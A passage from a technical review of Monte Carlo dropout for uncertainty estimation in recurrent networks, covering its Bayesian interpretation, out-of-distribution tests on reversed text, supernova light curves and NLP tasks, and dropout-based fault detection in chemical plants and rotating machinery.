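Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, reject the Bayesian interpretation, arguing that the masks allow only a finite number of weight settings. They fitted a curve made of ten fixed bumps, each multiplied by a weight, for which the exact posterior is a normal distribution. Ten masks, each 0 or 1, give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible curves. The true curve was not among them, so MC dropout gave it a probability of zero. The divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout distribution was infinite, compared with values between 0.8 and 4.2 for several Gaussian approximations.

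The zero probability matters less than it seems to. Any finite collection of networks, including an ensemble, would fail the same test. A Gaussian distribution also gives zero probability to any single setting of the weights, although its density there is positive. Gal and Ghahramani's derivation uses narrow bell curves for the spikes, so the density is positive everywhere. Most users care about the range of the forecasts, which 1,024 curves could represent well if they were in the right places.

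Le Folgoc and colleagues also argue that the curves are in the wrong places, an objection that is harder to answer. After training fixes the full set of weights, dropout produces every other setting by replacing some of those weights with zero. The dropout distribution therefore has many separate peaks even when the true posterior has only one, and the positions of the peaks don't indicate which other weights would fit the data. In the two-sensor example, dropping one sensor leaves a weight of about 0.56 on the other, so the model predicts only 56 percent of the true level. A weight of 1 on either sensor alone would fit the training data perfectly, but no mask produces it.

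Le Folgoc and colleagues propose a different interpretation, in which the random masks are part of the prior, so each weight has a prior probability $p$ of being absent. Training finds a single best value for the weights, but the masks used for prediction are still drawn from the prior. A full Bayesian treatment would also update the mask probabilities, so a weight clearly needed to fit the data would almost never be absent.

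Gal had considered a similar idea in *Deep Insights*, where one of his possible explanations for mixed results with the variational objective was that the dropout rate is part of the model rather than the approximation. He also derived an approximate posterior for a prior that sets some groups of weights exactly to zero. This posterior resembles dropout in that it randomly sets each group to zero or a learned value, but each group has its own probability of being zero, which depends on the data. Gal suggested that searching over dropout rates imitates this to some extent. However, a search usually covers only one rate per layer, so it can't assign different rates to two units in the same layer, even if the data show that one is essential and the other is useless.

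## Tests on unfamiliar sequences

The dropout spread doesn't measure distance from the training data, so experiments are needed to find out whether it rises on unfamiliar sequences. Between 2017 and 2022, several groups tested this by giving trained LSTMs reversed English text, artificial light curves of exploding stars, or real text of a kind absent from the training data. Some groups report the entropy gap, which is the mean predictive entropy on unfamiliar inputs minus the mean on ordinary test inputs. A positive gap is the desired result.

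### English text in reverse order

Fortunato and colleagues reversed the word order of the Penn Treebank test set, a continuous text of about 80,000 words. The reversed text contains the same words, so any change in entropy per word comes from their order alone. They expected the entropy to rise because reversed English doesn't resemble the training text.

| Network | Entropy gap (nats per word) |
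|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop, 10 draws of the weights | about 0.67 |
| Bayes by Backprop, mean weights | just below 0.65 |
| Dropout network, dropout switched off | just below 0.62 |
| Dropout network, MC dropout | below 0.58 |

All four gaps are positive, but MC dropout's is the smallest. Averaging over masks usually raises entropy because it blends different predictions. Here it evidently raised entropy more on the ordinary text than on the reversed text, so the dropout network distinguished the two texts better without its random masks.

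This comparison doesn't test recurrent variational dropout, because the dropout network was Zaremba and colleagues' LSTM, which applies dropout masks only between layers. Its recurrent weights were therefore the same in every pass, whereas Bayes by Backprop varied all the weights.

Fortunato and colleagues also treat a larger gap as a sign of better calibration, but a network can have a large gap and still be overconfident on both texts. Their figures suggest that this happened. With mean weights, the Bayes by Backprop network had an entropy of 4.48 nats per word on the reversed text, which implies about 3.83 on the ordinary text. A calibrated network's average entropy would match its average loss. This network's test perplexity of 75.5 corresponds to a loss of 4.32 nats per word, so it was overconfident by about half a nat per word even on ordinary English. Its entropy on reversed English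 was only about 0.16 nats higher than its loss on ordinary English.

The paper also compares the Bayes by Backprop network with a model that ignores the context and predicts each word by its frequency in the test set. Such a model would have an entropy of 6.33 nats, equivalent to choosing among about 560 equally likely words. On the reversed text, the network's predictions were as concentrated as a choice among 88.

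The gap is also an average over the whole text, so it doesn't show how well entropy would identify a single reversed sentence. If entropy varied from word to word with a standard deviation of 2 nats in both texts, a gap of 0.67 nats would give an AUROC of only 0.59 for single words. Averaging over sentences of 20 words would raise it to about 0.86 if the words' entropies were independent.

### Supernova light curves

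The most detailed of these studies comes from astronomy. Astronomers use type Ia supernovae, a kind of exploding star, to measure distances across the universe. Surveys find far more supernovae than anyone can examine with a spectrograph, so astronomers identify most of them from their light curves, which record brightness over time in several colour filters. In *SuperNNova*, Möller and de Boissière (2019) trained LSTMs for this task using either recurrent variational dropout or Bayes by Backprop, and compared them with an ordinary LSTM.

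The main task used about 1.8 million simulated light curves, half of them type Ia, with 80 percent for training. At each time step, the network receives the brightness in four filters, the measurement errors and the time since the last observation. It has two bidirectional layers, which process the curve forwards and backwards. The Bayesian networks make 50 passes per light curve. All three networks were almost equally accurate, at 96.92 percent for the ordinary network, 96.87 for MC dropout and 96.85 for Bayes by Backprop.

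Möller and de Boissière tried dropout rates of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and chose 0.01 because it gave the highest accuracy. This is a very low rate for estimating uncertainty. For a linear unit with fixed weights, it gives about a fifth of the spread that a rate of 0.2 would. The MC dropout network's average spread was still twice that of the Bayes by Backprop network, and Möller and de Boissière could not tell which was closer to correct.

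**Training size.** They first checked whether the spread shrinks with more data, as epistemic uncertainty should. They trained one network on 43 percent of the data and another on all of it, and ran both on the same test set. With the smaller training set, the average spread was larger for both Bayesian methods, by 0.005 and 0.007 on the probability scale, and the average entropy was more than 0.01 higher.

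This is the expected direction, and it shows that Osband and colleagues' proof about exact copies of the data doesn't describe every real dataset. But the result may have a simpler explanation, because a network trained on more data usually gives probabilities closer to 0 or 1, which leaves less room for the passes to differ. An ordinary network would also become more confident, and Möller and de Boissière don't report its change in entropy for comparison.

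**A biased training set.** A second test reproduced a bias in past astronomical surveys, which favoured objects that looked like type Ia supernovae and so don't cover the full variety. Möller and de Boissière trained some networks only on light curves that a standard fitting program for type Ia supernovae could handle, and others on a subset of the full collection. They tested both on the full range of supernovae. The biased training set lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point. For both Bayesian methods, it raised the average spread by more than 0.004 and the average entropy by more than 0.01. The training sets were of similar size, so the difference probably comes from their contents.

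To measure calibration, Möller and de Boissière sorted the predicted probabilities into ten bins and compared each bin's average with the actual fraction of type Ia supernovae in that bin. Their measure, which they call dispersion, is based on the squared differences, so lower is better.

| Network | Calibration dispersion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.006 ± 0.001 |
| MC dropout | 0.004 ± 0.002 |
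| Bayes by Backprop | 0.0005 ± 0.0004 |

Bayes by Backprop clearly performed best. The advantage of MC dropout over the ordinary network is about as large as the variation between training runs. The comparison slightly favours the Bayesian networks because Möller and de Boissière binned each of these networks' passes separately, which they found gave better calibration than using one prediction per light curve. The amount and type of training data could change the ordinary network's dispersion by up to 50 percent.

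The spread was also useful for finding mistakes on ordinary light curves. When Möller and de Boissière discarded every supernova with a spread above 0.05, they removed about as many wrongly accepted supernovae as when they raised the required probability from 0.5 to 0.9. The higher threshold cut these errors by a factor of four and lost less than 5 percent of the true type Ia supernovae. The spread therefore worked well here, but no better than the average probability, which requires no extra computation.

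They also show one supernova of another type that the MC dropout network misclassified as type Ia. The spread across passes was large, which they connect with the weak signal in the measurements. This spread is supposed to represent uncertainty about the model, but in that example it came at least partly from noise in the data.

### Four kinds of artificial light curve

Möller and de Boissière then made light curves that no supernova would produce. They reversed some simulated supernova light curves in time and shuffled the observations in others. They also generated random brightness values and smooth sine waves. These had the same observation times and range of brightness as the supernovae, so a simple range check would not have detected them.

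With MC dropout, the two-class network classified 4.8 percent of the reversed curves, 4.1 percent of the shuffled curves and 5.9 percent of the sine waves as type Ia. With Bayes by Backprop, it classified less than 3 percent of each kind as type Ia. These low rates are useful to an astronomer who wants a clean sample of type Ia supernovae, but less useful to one looking for new kinds of object, because the network's only other class was "not type Ia". A sine wave assigned to that class with a probability of 0.99 looks like a routine supernova of another type.

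The entropy gap is more informative here. It was positive for random and reversed curves with both Bayesian methods, and Bayes by Backprop had the largest gap. For sine waves and shuffled curves, the MC dropout gap was negative, so on average the network was more certain about these impossible curves than about real supernovae. An astronomer who sent the most uncertain cases for inspection would have tended to leave these curves out. More of the gaps were negative when the network had to classify supernovae into three or seven types.

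In the seven-class task, the MC dropout network gave some artificial curves a high average probability for one class, but its predictions varied widely between passes. For other curves, it gave all the classes similar low probabilities. Möller and de Boissière write in their introduction that SuperNNova is not susceptible to classifying unfamiliar samples with high confidence, but the negative gaps show that this claim is too strong.

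### Collapse onto one class

To investigate the negative gaps, Möller and de Boissière trained networks with and without recurrence to recognise images of handwritten digits, then tested them on rotated digits and images of random pixels. The recurrent networks received each image as a sequence, one row of pixels per time step.

Among the networks without recurrence, the ordinary one remained fairly confident on both rotated and random images. The MC dropout network did much better. For a slightly rotated digit, it gave the correct class a high probability with little variation between passes, and the variation increased as the rotation grew. For random images, it gave every class a low probability in nearly every pass, so the entropy of its prediction was appropriately high.

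Given random images, the recurrent MC dropout network instead settled on a single class and gave it a high probability. Möller and de Boissière call this a collapse and think it likely explains the negative gaps for supernovae. They suspect the supernova data made the problem worse, because brightness varies over several orders of magnitude and leaves artefacts even after rescaling.

Their account of the recurrent Bayes by Backprop network is inconsistent. In the text, they write that its probabilities for several classes varied widely on random images, but the caption of the figure showing these predictions states that the network collapsed and gave high-certainty predictions. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether learning a Gaussian distribution over the weights prevents collapse.

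Different dropout masks can produce different raw scores but nearly identical probabilities. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two raw scores. Suppose the masks shift this difference up or down by 2. If the difference is normally 1, the probability of the higher-scoring class varies between 0.27 and 0.95. If an unfamiliar input raises the difference to 8, the same shifts move the probability only between 0.9975 and 0.99995. Saturated units inside an LSTM can also make the shifts themselves smaller.

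The digit experiment is only a demonstration on a few images, and it doesn't isolate the effect of recurrence. Möller and de Boissière found that the recurrent networks behaved well on unfamiliar images only after extensive tuning. The risk of collapse therefore depends on the settings, and a user who has no examples of unfamiliar data can't easily tune against it.

### The supernova tests repeated

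*Bayesian Neural Networks for classification tasks in the Rubin big data era* (Möller and de Boissière, 2022) repeated three of the four tests with newer simulations that also included unusual type Ia supernovae. The table compares the entropy gaps in the two-class task. The 2019 paper reports only whether each gap was positive or negative.

| Artificial curves | MC dropout, 2019 | MC dropout, 2022 | Bayes by Backprop, 2022 | Ordinary LSTM, 2022 |
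|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | Positive | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Shuffled | Negative | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Random | Positive | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Sine waves | Negative | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Two of the three MC dropout gaps changed sign. The gap for shuffled curves went from negative to the largest positive one, while the gap for random curves went from positive to negative. Möller and de Boissière suggest that random curves may resemble faint, noisy supernovae, but this doesn't explain why the gap was positive in 2019. Neither paper reports how much the gaps vary between training runs, so the changes could come from the new simulations or from chance. Either way, one network's result on one kind of artificial curve is weak evidence of how another network will behave on it.

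The 2022 table does include the ordinary LSTM, so readers can judge what the Bayesian methods add. They raised the entropy gap by 0.03 to 0.07 on reversed and shuffled curves and made no difference on random curves. For scale, a prediction of 0.5 for each of two classes has an entropy of 0.69.

Bayes by Backprop was the best calibrated in 2019. In 2022, all three networks were close to perfectly calibrated, but the low probabilities they gave for type Ia were somewhat too low, particularly with Bayes by Backprop.

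In their 2022 paper, Möller and de Boissière also tested the networks, which had been trained on simulations of the Dark Energy Survey, on likely type Ia supernovae observed by another survey, the Zwicky Transient Facility. On simulated type Ia supernovae like those in training, the MC dropout network gave an average probability of 0.9, with a spread of 0.002. On the candidates from the other survey, the probability fell to 0.6 and the spread rose to 0.19. Bayes by Backprop gave the same probabilities, and its spread rose from 0.001 to 0.27.

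This is the largest response in any of the supernova tests, but several things changed at once. The new light curves were real instead of simulated, came from a different telescope, and contained only early observations. A supernova is harder to classify before its light curve is complete. In the 2019 study, the ordinary network was 87.6 percent accurate at peak brightness and 96.9 percent with the whole curve. Early observations from the familiar survey would probably have produced some of the extra spread too. A fairer test would compare early curves from both surveys.

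### New topics and unrelated text

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested an LSTM on newsgroup posts covering 20 topics. They trained the network to recognise ten of the topics and used posts on the other ten as a moderate shift. For a larger shift, they used text from the unrelated One Billion Word Benchmark. The network was small, with a single layer of 32 units. Without dropout, it classified 95.5 percent of ordinary test posts correctly.

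They compared six ways of estimating uncertainty. The dropout network used a dropout rate of 0.1 on both the LSTM and output layers, and made five passes. They don't specify whether the masks stayed fixed over time, or whether the masks also covered the recurrent connections. Another version applied dropout only before the output layer. The other four were the ordinary network, temperature scaling, Bayes by Backprop on the output layer alone, and an ensemble of ten separately trained LSTMs.

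Most methods gave the highest entropy on the unrelated text, lower on the new topics and the lowest on ordinary posts, which is the desired order. Full MC dropout separated ordinary posts from the other two groups more clearly than the ordinary network did. Dropout before the output layer gave similar entropy to full MC dropout on ordinary posts, but lower entropy on the new topics and the unrelated text. This fits the earlier argument that masks on the output layer can't reveal uncertainty about the hidden state.

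Ovadia and colleagues also mixed ordinary and unfamiliar texts, kept only the predictions above a chosen confidence level and measured how many were correct. An unfamiliar text belongs to none of the ten topics, so any prediction kept for one counts as an error. The ensemble did much better than every other method. The two methods that randomised only the output layer did worse than the ordinary network, because they gave more wrong answers with high confidence.

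The results for text appear as graphs without numerical scores, so their size is hard to compare with results from other studies. The unrelated text may also have been easy to recognise by its length. Each input had 250 positions, and the program filled the unused ones with zeros. The One Billion Word Benchmark consists of single sentences, so most of each input from it was probably zeros. The new topics are a better test of whether entropy responds to content.

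Another test used DNA sequences and a convolutional network instead of a recurrent one. The network learned to identify ten classes of bacteria and was then tested on sequences from those classes and 60 others. The ensemble again did best, and MC dropout beat the ordinary network. Even among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9, the best method was right less than 65 percent of the time.

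Ovadia and colleagues did not report results for a full Bayes by Backprop LSTM. They write that the method was hard to get working on LSTMs, although it had been the most robust on small images of handwritten digits.

### Three languages

Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, provide the most direct comparison of recurrent methods on real text. They used three tasks:

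- **English:** identify what a user wants from a voice command. The unfamiliar inputs were commands outside the system's range.
- **Danish:** find names in news text. The unfamiliar inputs were 109 tweets.
- **Finnish:** label each word's part of speech. The unfamiliar inputs came from hospital records, online forums, tweets and poetry.

The recurrent methods included recurrent variational dropout, Bayes by Backprop and an ensemble of ten LSTMs. *Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration with Finite-State Probabilistic RNNs* (Wang, Lawrence and Niepert, 2020) introduced another, a network designed to produce uncertainty without random weights. At each time step, the network calculates the probability of moving to each of a limited set of learned states, then draws randomly from these probabilities to form the next hidden state. Repeated runs can follow different paths through the states, and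 their disagreement serves as the uncertainty estimate.

Ulmer and colleagues trained each model five times and measured how well its uncertainty separated unfamiliar from ordinary inputs. The table gives the average AUROC. For comparison, it includes MC dropout applied to BERT, a transformer pretrained on a large amount of text.

| Model | English | Danish | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
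| Recurrent variational dropout | Did not converge | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Bayes by Backprop LSTM | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| LSTM with random state changes | Did not converge | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Ensemble of ten LSTMs | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| BERT with MC dropout | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

Recurrent variational dropout produced no usable model in English, did modestly better than the ordinary LSTM in Danish, and performed close to chance in Finnish. The ensemble was the only recurrent method that beat the ordinary LSTM on all three tasks.

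The scores somewhat overstate how well every model would do in use, because Ulmer and colleagues calculated several uncertainty measures and reported the best one in each case. A user would have to choose a measure before seeing the unfamiliar data, and no measure was best throughout. The Danish scores also have a sampling error of about 0.03, because they come from only 109 tweets. The Bayes by Backprop score of 0.65 had a standard deviation of 0.17 across training runs, so some runs were probably near chance.

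The failures in Finnish came from poor training more than from poor uncertainty estimates. Recurrent variational dropout and Bayes by Backprop both labelled only 27 percent of words correctly, compared with 75 percent for the ordinary LSTM. Both had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and here gives each label equal weight, of 0.03. With 16 labels, a network that gave every word the same label and was right 27 percent of the time would also score 0.03. Both networks probably did almost exactly this, which would leave them little basis for telling one sentence from another. In Danish, the dropout network's F1 score was only 0.08, compared with 0.26 for the ordinary LSTM. Its 90 percent accuracy is weak evidence of good training, because most words in news text aren't names.

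One of the Finnish dropout results also can't be right as reported. Ulmer and colleagues formed a set of likely labels for each word and report that the sets averaged 1.35 labels and contained the correct one 97 percent of the time. At least 65 percent of the sets must then have had a single label, so the network's first choice was correct for at least 62 percent of words. This contradicts the accuracy of 27 percent, unless the two figures cover different words.

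The English network failed even after an extensive search over settings, and Ulmer and colleagues could not find a clear reason. Recurrent variational dropout had also done badly in Ulmer's 2019 experiments. The supernova networks trained without this trouble, but they used a dropout rate of 0.01, while the Danish and Finnish networks used rates between 0.12 and 0.39. This suggests that the method can be hard to train at the rates that would produce a substantial spread, though it doesn't prove that the higher rates caused the failures.

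The amount of shift may explain much of the difference between the three tasks. To check that their unfamiliar texts really were unusual, Ulmer and colleagues fitted a simple model of three-word sequences to each training set and measured its perplexity:

| Language | Ordinary test text | Unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|
| English | 53 | 120 |
| Danish | 419 | 524 |
| Finnish | 1,375 | 1,285 |

The unfamiliar English commands were far more surprising than the ordinary ones, and every LSTM that trained successfully detected them well. The unfamiliar Finnish text was no more surprising than the ordinary test text. Ulmer and colleagues point out that Finnish builds long words from many parts, which makes most sequences rare. A low AUROC in Finnish may therefore mean that the two groups were hard for any method to distinguish.

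Ulmer and colleagues also varied the size of the training set. The LSTMs' detection scores changed little. For the BERT models, more data sometimes made uncertainty a worse predictor of errors on unfamiliar text. The researchers speculate that with more training, these models lose features that would have produced higher uncertainty.

### What each kind of test changes

A network can pass one of these tests for reasons that don't help with another. Reversing a sequence preserves every value and keeps neighbouring values together, so only the direction is wrong. A network can detect this only if it has learned the direction, for example that a supernova usually brightens faster than it fades. Shuffling also preserves the values, but breaks up gradual rises and falls. It would hardly affect a network that relied mainly on the colours within each night. SuperNNova doesn't seem to rely mainly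 on these colours, because its ordinary version was just as accurate when Möller and de Boissière rescaled each filter separately, which blurs them.

Random values and sine waves come from outside the dataset, but they are not necessarily harder to classify. Random values can look like a weak signal, which is common in the training data. A sine wave is strong, regular and looks nothing like a type Ia supernova, so "not type Ia" is a reasonable answer in the two-class task. High confidence in that answer is a failure only if the user wanted a warning that the object isn't a supernova at all.

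When testers change sequences artificially, they know exactly what is different. Tweets or data from a new telescope differ in several ways at once, so a rise in uncertainty could come from length, noise or missing observations. However, users routinely encounter changes like these, such as a new survey or topic, and would not expect artificial ones, such as telescope observations in random order.

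### When the measures disagree

The result of a test can also depend on the uncertainty measure. On random digit images, the feed-forward MC dropout network gave all classes a low probability in nearly every pass. The entropy of its predictions was high but their spread across passes was low, so a user who checked only the spread would have missed the unfamiliar images. Mutual information would also have been low, since the passes agreed.

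The change of telescope had the opposite effect. For two classes and a small spread, the mutual information in nats is approximately

$$I \approx \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{2\,\bar\pi\,(1-\bar\pi)}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average probability of type Ia and $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the passes. We can treat the averages that Möller and de Boissière report for MC dropout as if they described one typical light curve from each survey:

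| | Familiar survey | New survey |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Spread | 0.002 | 0.19 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Mutual information | 0.00002 | 0.08 |

On the new survey, the entropy doubles and the mutual information grows by a factor of more than 3,000, but the mutual information is still only about a ninth of the entropy. Under the usual interpretation, the other eight ninths are aleatoric uncertainty, although the network had never received data from this telescope.

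Ulmer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they plotted uncertainty word by word for Finnish sentences. Mutual information was low for most models, and they concluded that most of the uncertainty may be aleatoric. Low mutual information can't establish this, because it also occurs when the passes are too similar to reflect the real uncertainty about the weights.

The average entropy gap can also be misleading. Suppose ordinary inputs have an average entropy of 0.10, and a network gives an entropy of 0.01 on 80 percent of the unfamiliar inputs and 0.60 on the rest. The unfamiliar inputs then average 0.128, so the gap is positive, even though the network appears more certain on four out of five of them than on an average ordinary input. An AUROC would reveal the problem because it compares individual inputs, and in this example it could be as low as 0.2.

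## Faulty sensors and process faults

In a plant, the outputs of repeated dropout passes can trigger two kinds of alarm. A residual alarm fires when the measured value lies far outside the network's predicted band, and a spread alarm fires when the band becomes unusually wide. The experiments on reversed text and artificial light curves tested spread alarms. Many monitoring systems instead use residual alarms, which become less sensitive as the band widens.

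### Two alarms from the same passes

A residual alarm scores each measurement $y$ by its distance from the average forecast $\bar y$, in units of the band's standard deviation $s$:

$$z = \frac{|y - \bar y|}{s}$$

Suppose a fault produces a residual of 3 and the score is the residual divided by the spread $s$. With $s = 1$ the score is 3, which sets off an alarm with a threshold of 2. If the fault also disturbs the network's inputs and raises $s$ to 2, the score falls to 1.5 and the alarm does not go off. An alarm on the spread itself, set to go off at $s = 1.5$, would catch the second case but miss the first.

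The alarms also differ in when they can fire. The band is available as soon as the network makes its forecast, but the residual can't be computed until the measurement arrives, a day later for a 24-hour forecast. In virtual sensing, the network estimates a quantity that the plant doesn't measure in live use, so there is no residual and only the spread is available.

Many detectors predict the next reading of the same sensors that supply their inputs. A faulty reading then counts first as a target and afterwards as an input. When a sensor suddenly jumps, the first wrong reading meets a narrow band computed from good readings, so its score is high. From the next step on, the wrong reading can shift the forecast and widen the band. A slow fault has no such first step. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, and a sensor error of size $a$ leaves a residual of $0.5a$ and a dropout standard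 deviation of $0.2a$. In a linear network, both would grow in proportion like this. The score is

$$z = \frac{0.5a}{\sqrt{0.09 + 0.04a^2}}$$

which is 1.4 for $a = 1$ and 2.2 for $a = 3$, and never exceeds 2.5. An alarm with a threshold of 3 would not fire however large the error became.

*Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber* (2017) describes a residual alarm for Uber, which tracks millions of metrics a day. The alarm sends an alert when a new value falls outside the 95 percent interval of a network with MC dropout. A few hundred passes through the network take less than ten milliseconds per metric. In a test, the alarm caught every anomaly, and 80.95 percent of its alerts were correct. That percentage matches 17 out of 21, so the test may have been small.

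The dropout rate affects how sensitive such an alarm is. *Multivariate Anomaly Detection based on Prediction Intervals Constructed using Deep Learning* (2021) takes its intervals from percentiles of an LSTM's dropout forecasts. It compares four rates between 15 and 60 percent and chooses 15 percent, where the forecast error was close to that of the network without dropout and varied least over 35 repetitions. A rate chosen for accuracy and stability may still give intervals too narrow or too wide for the number of false alarms an operator can accept.

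### A fault detector for chemical plants

Sun, Paiva and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Detection and Identification Using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks*, built a residual alarm on recurrent variational dropout. It works as follows:

1. Collect records of normal operation. The method needs no examples of faults.
2. Train one network to predict the next value of every variable from the current values and the hidden state. In their main test there are 52 variables, of which 41 are measurements and 11 are settings that the control system adjusts, such as valve positions.
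3. At each time step, run many passes with different masks and compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance $S$ of the predictions. The covariance includes the noise term $1/\tau$ for every variable.
4. When the next values $x$ arrive, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance, $M^2 = (x-\mu)^\top S^{-1}(x-\mu)$.
5. Raise an alarm if $M^2$ exceeds a threshold, chosen so that 5 percent of normal validation data would exceed it.
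6. To find the affected variables, divide each variable's residual by its own standard deviation and keep the sign, which tells the operator whether the value is too high or too low.

With one variable, $M^2$ is the square of the score $z$. With several, it also depends on how their predictions vary together. If two predicted temperatures rise and fall together across the passes, a measurement in which one is high and the other low has a large $M^2$, even if each lies within its own band. A joint residual alarm can therefore catch contradictory sensors, even though the spread in the earlier two-sensor example did not respond to them.

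This requires many passes. A covariance estimated from 10 passes can describe variation in at most nine directions, so with 52 variables the constant noise term would set the band in the other 43. Sun and colleagues used 400 passes and found no significant difference above 100.

Setting the threshold on normal data makes the overall size of the bands unimportant. If every covariance were four times too large, $M^2$ and its threshold would both be four times too small, and the same readings would set off the alarm. The bands were probably too narrow for the most extreme errors. For single variables, the threshold set on normal data was 4.8 standard deviations. If the errors followed a Gaussian distribution, only about one reading in 630,000 would lie that far out, and the validation set had about 50,000.

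The threshold can't correct the balance between the noise term and the dropout spread. Sun and colleagues print the formula for $\tau$ with $p$ where $1-p$ belongs, as Ulmer did. If their code does the same, the noise term is too large and the band varies less than it should.

### Results on a simulated plant and a real one

The main test used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant long used as a benchmark. Sun and colleagues trained on 480 readings, one every three minutes. They simulated 21 process faults, such as the loss of a feed stream, and recorded 800 readings over the 40 hours after each fault began.

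They compared the network with principal component analysis (PCA), which learns the directions in which variables vary together in normal operation and measures how unusual a new reading is. The reduced version keeps only the most important directions. Dynamic PCA also includes the previous reading. The table averages their results by fault type and gives the percentage of readings that set off an alarm after the fault began.

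| Method | 3 faults that the control system absorbs | 3 faults that it brings back under control | 15 faults that it can't control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with dropout | 5.7 | 100 | 89.8 |
| PCA, reduced | 8.5 | 77.2 | 78.8 |
| PCA, full | 20.6 | 100 | 93.9 |
| Dynamic PCA, reduced | 8.7 | 78.2 | 80.3 |
| Dynamic PCA, full | 26.8 | 100 | 94.6 |

Low values are better in the first column, because those faults require no action from the operator. The network clearly beat both reduced versions, flagging 88 percent of readings under Fault 19, for example, while reduced PCA flagged 25 percent. But full PCA matched or beat the network on all 15 uncontrollable faults. The network's advantage over full PCA is that it raised fewer alarms about disturbances that the control system had already handled.

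Some of full PCA's extra alarms may be ordinary false alarms. Sun and colleagues set every method's threshold to give a false alarm rate of 5 percent on normal data, and apparently checked the rate on the same data. In the run with Fault 3, full PCA marked several variables as abnormal before the fault began, so its false alarm rate on new data was probably higher than 5 percent. Even 5 percent is a lot for an operator, because a reading every three minutes would produce 24 false alarms a day.

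Sun and colleagues don't report detection delays, but their detection rates limit how long the delays could have been. Under Fault 1, a change in feed composition, the network missed only two of the 800 readings, so its first alarm came within nine minutes. Under Fault 21 it missed 416, so the first alarm could have come immediately or taken almost 21 hours.

The plots of individual variables were more useful than an alarm alone. In Fault 5, the temperature of the condenser's cooling water suddenly changes. About 32 variables oscillated for ten hours and then returned to normal, and only the cooling water flow remained high because the controller was compensating. The network's plot showed this sequence, while reduced PCA stopped detecting the fault once the oscillation ended.

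These results support the recurrent model more than they support the dropout spread. The network that worked best on this plant was linear, and Sun and colleagues didn't test it with a band of constant width, which would have shown whether the changing dropout spread improved detection.

The second test used two months of data from a real amine tower, with 20 sensors read every minute. Operators had recorded two episodes of foaming, and the network detected both. Reduced PCA missed the first and caught only part of the second. Full PCA detected both but kept raising alarms long after the second ended. The network also flagged several periods that the operators had not recorded, and Sun and colleagues confirmed unusual fluctuations in the data. Two recorded events are too few to calculate a reliable detection rate.

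In this plant the passes formed several clusters, so a mean and covariance described them poorly. Sun and colleagues instead compared the density of passes around the measurement with the density around its nearest neighbours among the passes. They don't explain the clusters. One possible cause is the dropout masks, since passes that drop an influential sensor can form their own cluster even when the plant has only one likely future.

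### Faults absent from the training data

A fault classifier can't use a residual alarm, because nobody knows the machine's true condition when the reading arrives. It has to rely on its class probabilities and how much they vary. Jin, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Monte Carlo Dropout Classification Models with Unsupervised Learning Tasks*, tested this approach on a large water chiller. They trained a fully connected (not recurrent) MC dropout classifier on normal operation and the most severe form of six faults, then tested it on milder forms and on a seventh fault, excess oil, absent from the training data.

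The classifier raised an alarm when the average fault probability plus its spread across passes exceeded a threshold set on normal data. Jin and colleagues trained a second version that also learned to reconstruct the inputs from one of its hidden layers.

| Chiller condition | Flagged by the classifier (%) | Flagged with the extra task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Known faults, mildest form | 50.3 | 61.8 |
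| Known faults, severest form | 100 | 100 |
| Excess oil, absent from training | 13.3 | 99.9 |

The ordinary classifier flagged the new fault only about twice as often as it flagged normal operation. Jin and colleagues explain that a classifier keeps the features that separate its training classes and discards the rest. If excess oil mainly changes discarded features, every pass receives much the same information as in normal operation, and the predictions vary little between dropout masks. Reconstructing the inputs forces the network to keep more of that information. They applied this task only to normal data, to lower the uncertainty there so that deviations would stand out.

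They hoped an argument from entropy would show why the extra task helps, but they acknowledge that it doesn't settle what happens on new faults. The benefit also varied. On images of digits absent from training, the ordinary classifier already flagged 99.8 percent, leaving little room for improvement. The chiller result comes from a single held-out fault, but the explanation doesn't depend on the type of network, so an LSTM classifier could fail in the same way.

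Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Fault Diagnosis of a Rotating Machinery*, tested a classifier with an LSTM on short vibration records from a motor bearing. The classifier applies dropout only to the LSTM's output. They left each of six conditions out of training in turn and flagged records whose predictive entropy was higher than usual for familiar data. With 10 passes, the dropout network flagged 71 percent of records from the missing condition and 9 percent of familiar ones. An ensemble of four separately trained networks, two of them with LSTMs, flagged 98 percent and 10 percent. The ensemble also ran in less than half the time because it needed only four passes.

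Results varied widely around the average. The dropout network flagged 89 percent of records of one outer-ring fault, but only 41 percent of healthy records when it had trained on faults alone. All these figures may be optimistic, because neighbouring records shared 312 of their 512 data points and Jalayer and colleagues split the records between training and testing at random. Many familiar test records therefore overlapped with the training data, which would have made the network's predictions for them look more certain than its predictions for new records from the same machine.

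### Five kinds of sensor fault

Researchers have recently tended to study uncertainty and sensor faults separately. *Factorized axis convolutional gated recurrent unit with dynamic adaptive pooling* (2026) uses a GRU with MC dropout to predict the remaining life of bearings. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines*, Sharma (2025) trained a bidirectional LSTM with a learned noise output. The model's 95 percent intervals contained the true value 93.5 to 95.2 percent of the time. Good coverage on a standard dataset doesn't guarantee that the intervals will widen when a sensor breaks.

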